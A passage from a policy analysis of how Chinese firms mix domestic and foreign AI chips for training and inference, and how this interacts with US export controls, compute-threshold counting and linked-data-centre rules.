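China's independence in AI chips therefore depends mainly on its factories, because neither a dominant Huawei nor good mixing software can make up for missing dies and memory. A strong single maker seems to matter more than mixing for training the largest models. Mixing is more useful for everything else, because it puts the smaller makers' chips to use and keeps customers from depending completely on Huawei.

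### Why mixing matters more for inference

Inference accounts for about three quarters of China's AI computing. Chen reports that China's daily use of tokens nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, to about 500 trillion. Most inference consists of separate requests, so an operator can spread it over different types of chip without connecting the chips to each other.

Dividing each request between domestic and foreign chips also lets each scarce foreign chip serve more users. If prefill takes a share *f* of a high-end chip's time, moving all of it to domestic chips lets the high-end chip decode 1 / (1 − *f*) times as many tokens. SenseTime's estimate of two to three times as many tokens per high-end chip implies that prefill had taken half to two thirds of the chip's time. By the same calculation, a company with 10,000 H200s and enough domestic chips for prefill could serve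 as many users as if it had 20,000 to 30,000 H200s.

The division also suits the controls, because American rules restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory to China as well as finished chips, and prefill needs much less memory bandwidth than decode. Huawei designed its Ascend 950PR, which has slower memory, for this situation. Companies that sell the systems reported most of the measured gains, including Hygon's, but the method does not need a breakthrough to be useful.

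### Does mixing weaken the controls?

People who think mixing weakens export controls can point out that the controls depend on keeping good chips scarce. If a Chinese company can combine a few thousand H200s with older Nvidia chips and several kinds of domestic chip, each permitted chip is worth more to it. Old chips that the controls were supposed to make obsolete also stay useful longer. A limit on each chip's speed achieves less if the buyer can make up for it by using a larger number of weaker chips.

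The last argument is only partly about mixing, because a buyer can also build a large uniform cluster of weak chips. Mixing matters more for limits on quantity, because a buyer can combine small allowances of different products. To be effective, a quantity limit would have to cover all products together.

Mixing can also be read as a sign that the controls are working. A company that could buy 50,000 identical B200s would not spend months making three kinds of chip work together. American laboratories, which can buy the best chips, use several types but keep each large training run on one type, as far as outsiders know. Chinese researchers have published most of the work on training runs that mix chips, which fits with their needing it more.

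However, mixing alone is weak evidence for this view. Meta uses both AMD and Nvidia chips even though it faces no export controls, and buyers everywhere face shortages. Part of China's shortage also comes from Beijing's own import restrictions. American rules stop Chinese buyers from getting chips faster than the H200, but Beijing was the main obstacle to buying the H200 itself until Nvidia stopped shipping it.

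Both readings can be partly right, since one is about why companies mix chips and the other is about how much they gain. The controls probably push Chinese companies towards mixing. The gain looks modest for training, where China's largest domestic runs have managed without mixing, and larger for inference. If a run on mixed chips that synchronised at every step produced a leading Chinese model, or if Chinese companies came to need far fewer foreign chips for each user they serve, either would be strong evidence that the controls had become less effective.

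### Countries that buy from both sides

Export controls also affect countries that want both American and Chinese chips. A data-centre operator in Malaysia might buy H200s for local customers and Ascends for Chinese ones. The operator now needs a licence for the H200s unless it belongs to an American company. It also takes a legal risk with the Ascends, because the US government treats the use of Huawei's advanced chips anywhere in the world as a possible violation of its controls.

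An operator that has both American and foreign-made chips and sells computing to Chinese companies has good reason to keep the two kinds of chip apart. Under the November rule, American chips remain under export controls even when someone combines them with foreign-made products, however small the American share is. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese companies from the rest. An operator can do that by keeping the two kinds of chip in separate halls, but using both kinds in one run for a Chinese customer would bring the American chips under the rule.

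Governments also have to watch their operators, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

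Mixed systems also make computing power harder to count. Suppose an operator uses 500 H200s and 5,000 Ascend 910Cs together for a Chinese customer. The H200s have a combined TPP of 7.9 million, below the limit of 12 million, and the Ascends add another 60 million. The operator exceeds the limit only if the Ascends count towards it. Counting them would make American rules restrict a customer mainly because of its Chinese chips, but leaving them out would ignore most of the computing power the customer receives.

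The total also depends on the number format. Nvidia's Rubin has a TPP of about 64,000 at 16 bits but 200,000 at 4 bits. If the 4-bit value counts, 60 Rubin GPUs reach the limit, fewer than the 72 in a single rack. A model that trains at 16 bits can't use most of the 4-bit speed.

BIS has tried to prevent operators from splitting a large system into small ones by applying the limit to "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites with 700 H200s each would each be below the limit, but their combined TPP would be 33 million.

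Clusters that train separate copies of a model and periodically merge them would probably count as linked, but an inspector might not notice the link. If the model has 100 billion parameters and the copies are merged every two hours, each site sends 200 GB per merge, an average of about 0.2 gigabits per second. That would hardly stand out in a data centre's ordinary traffic.
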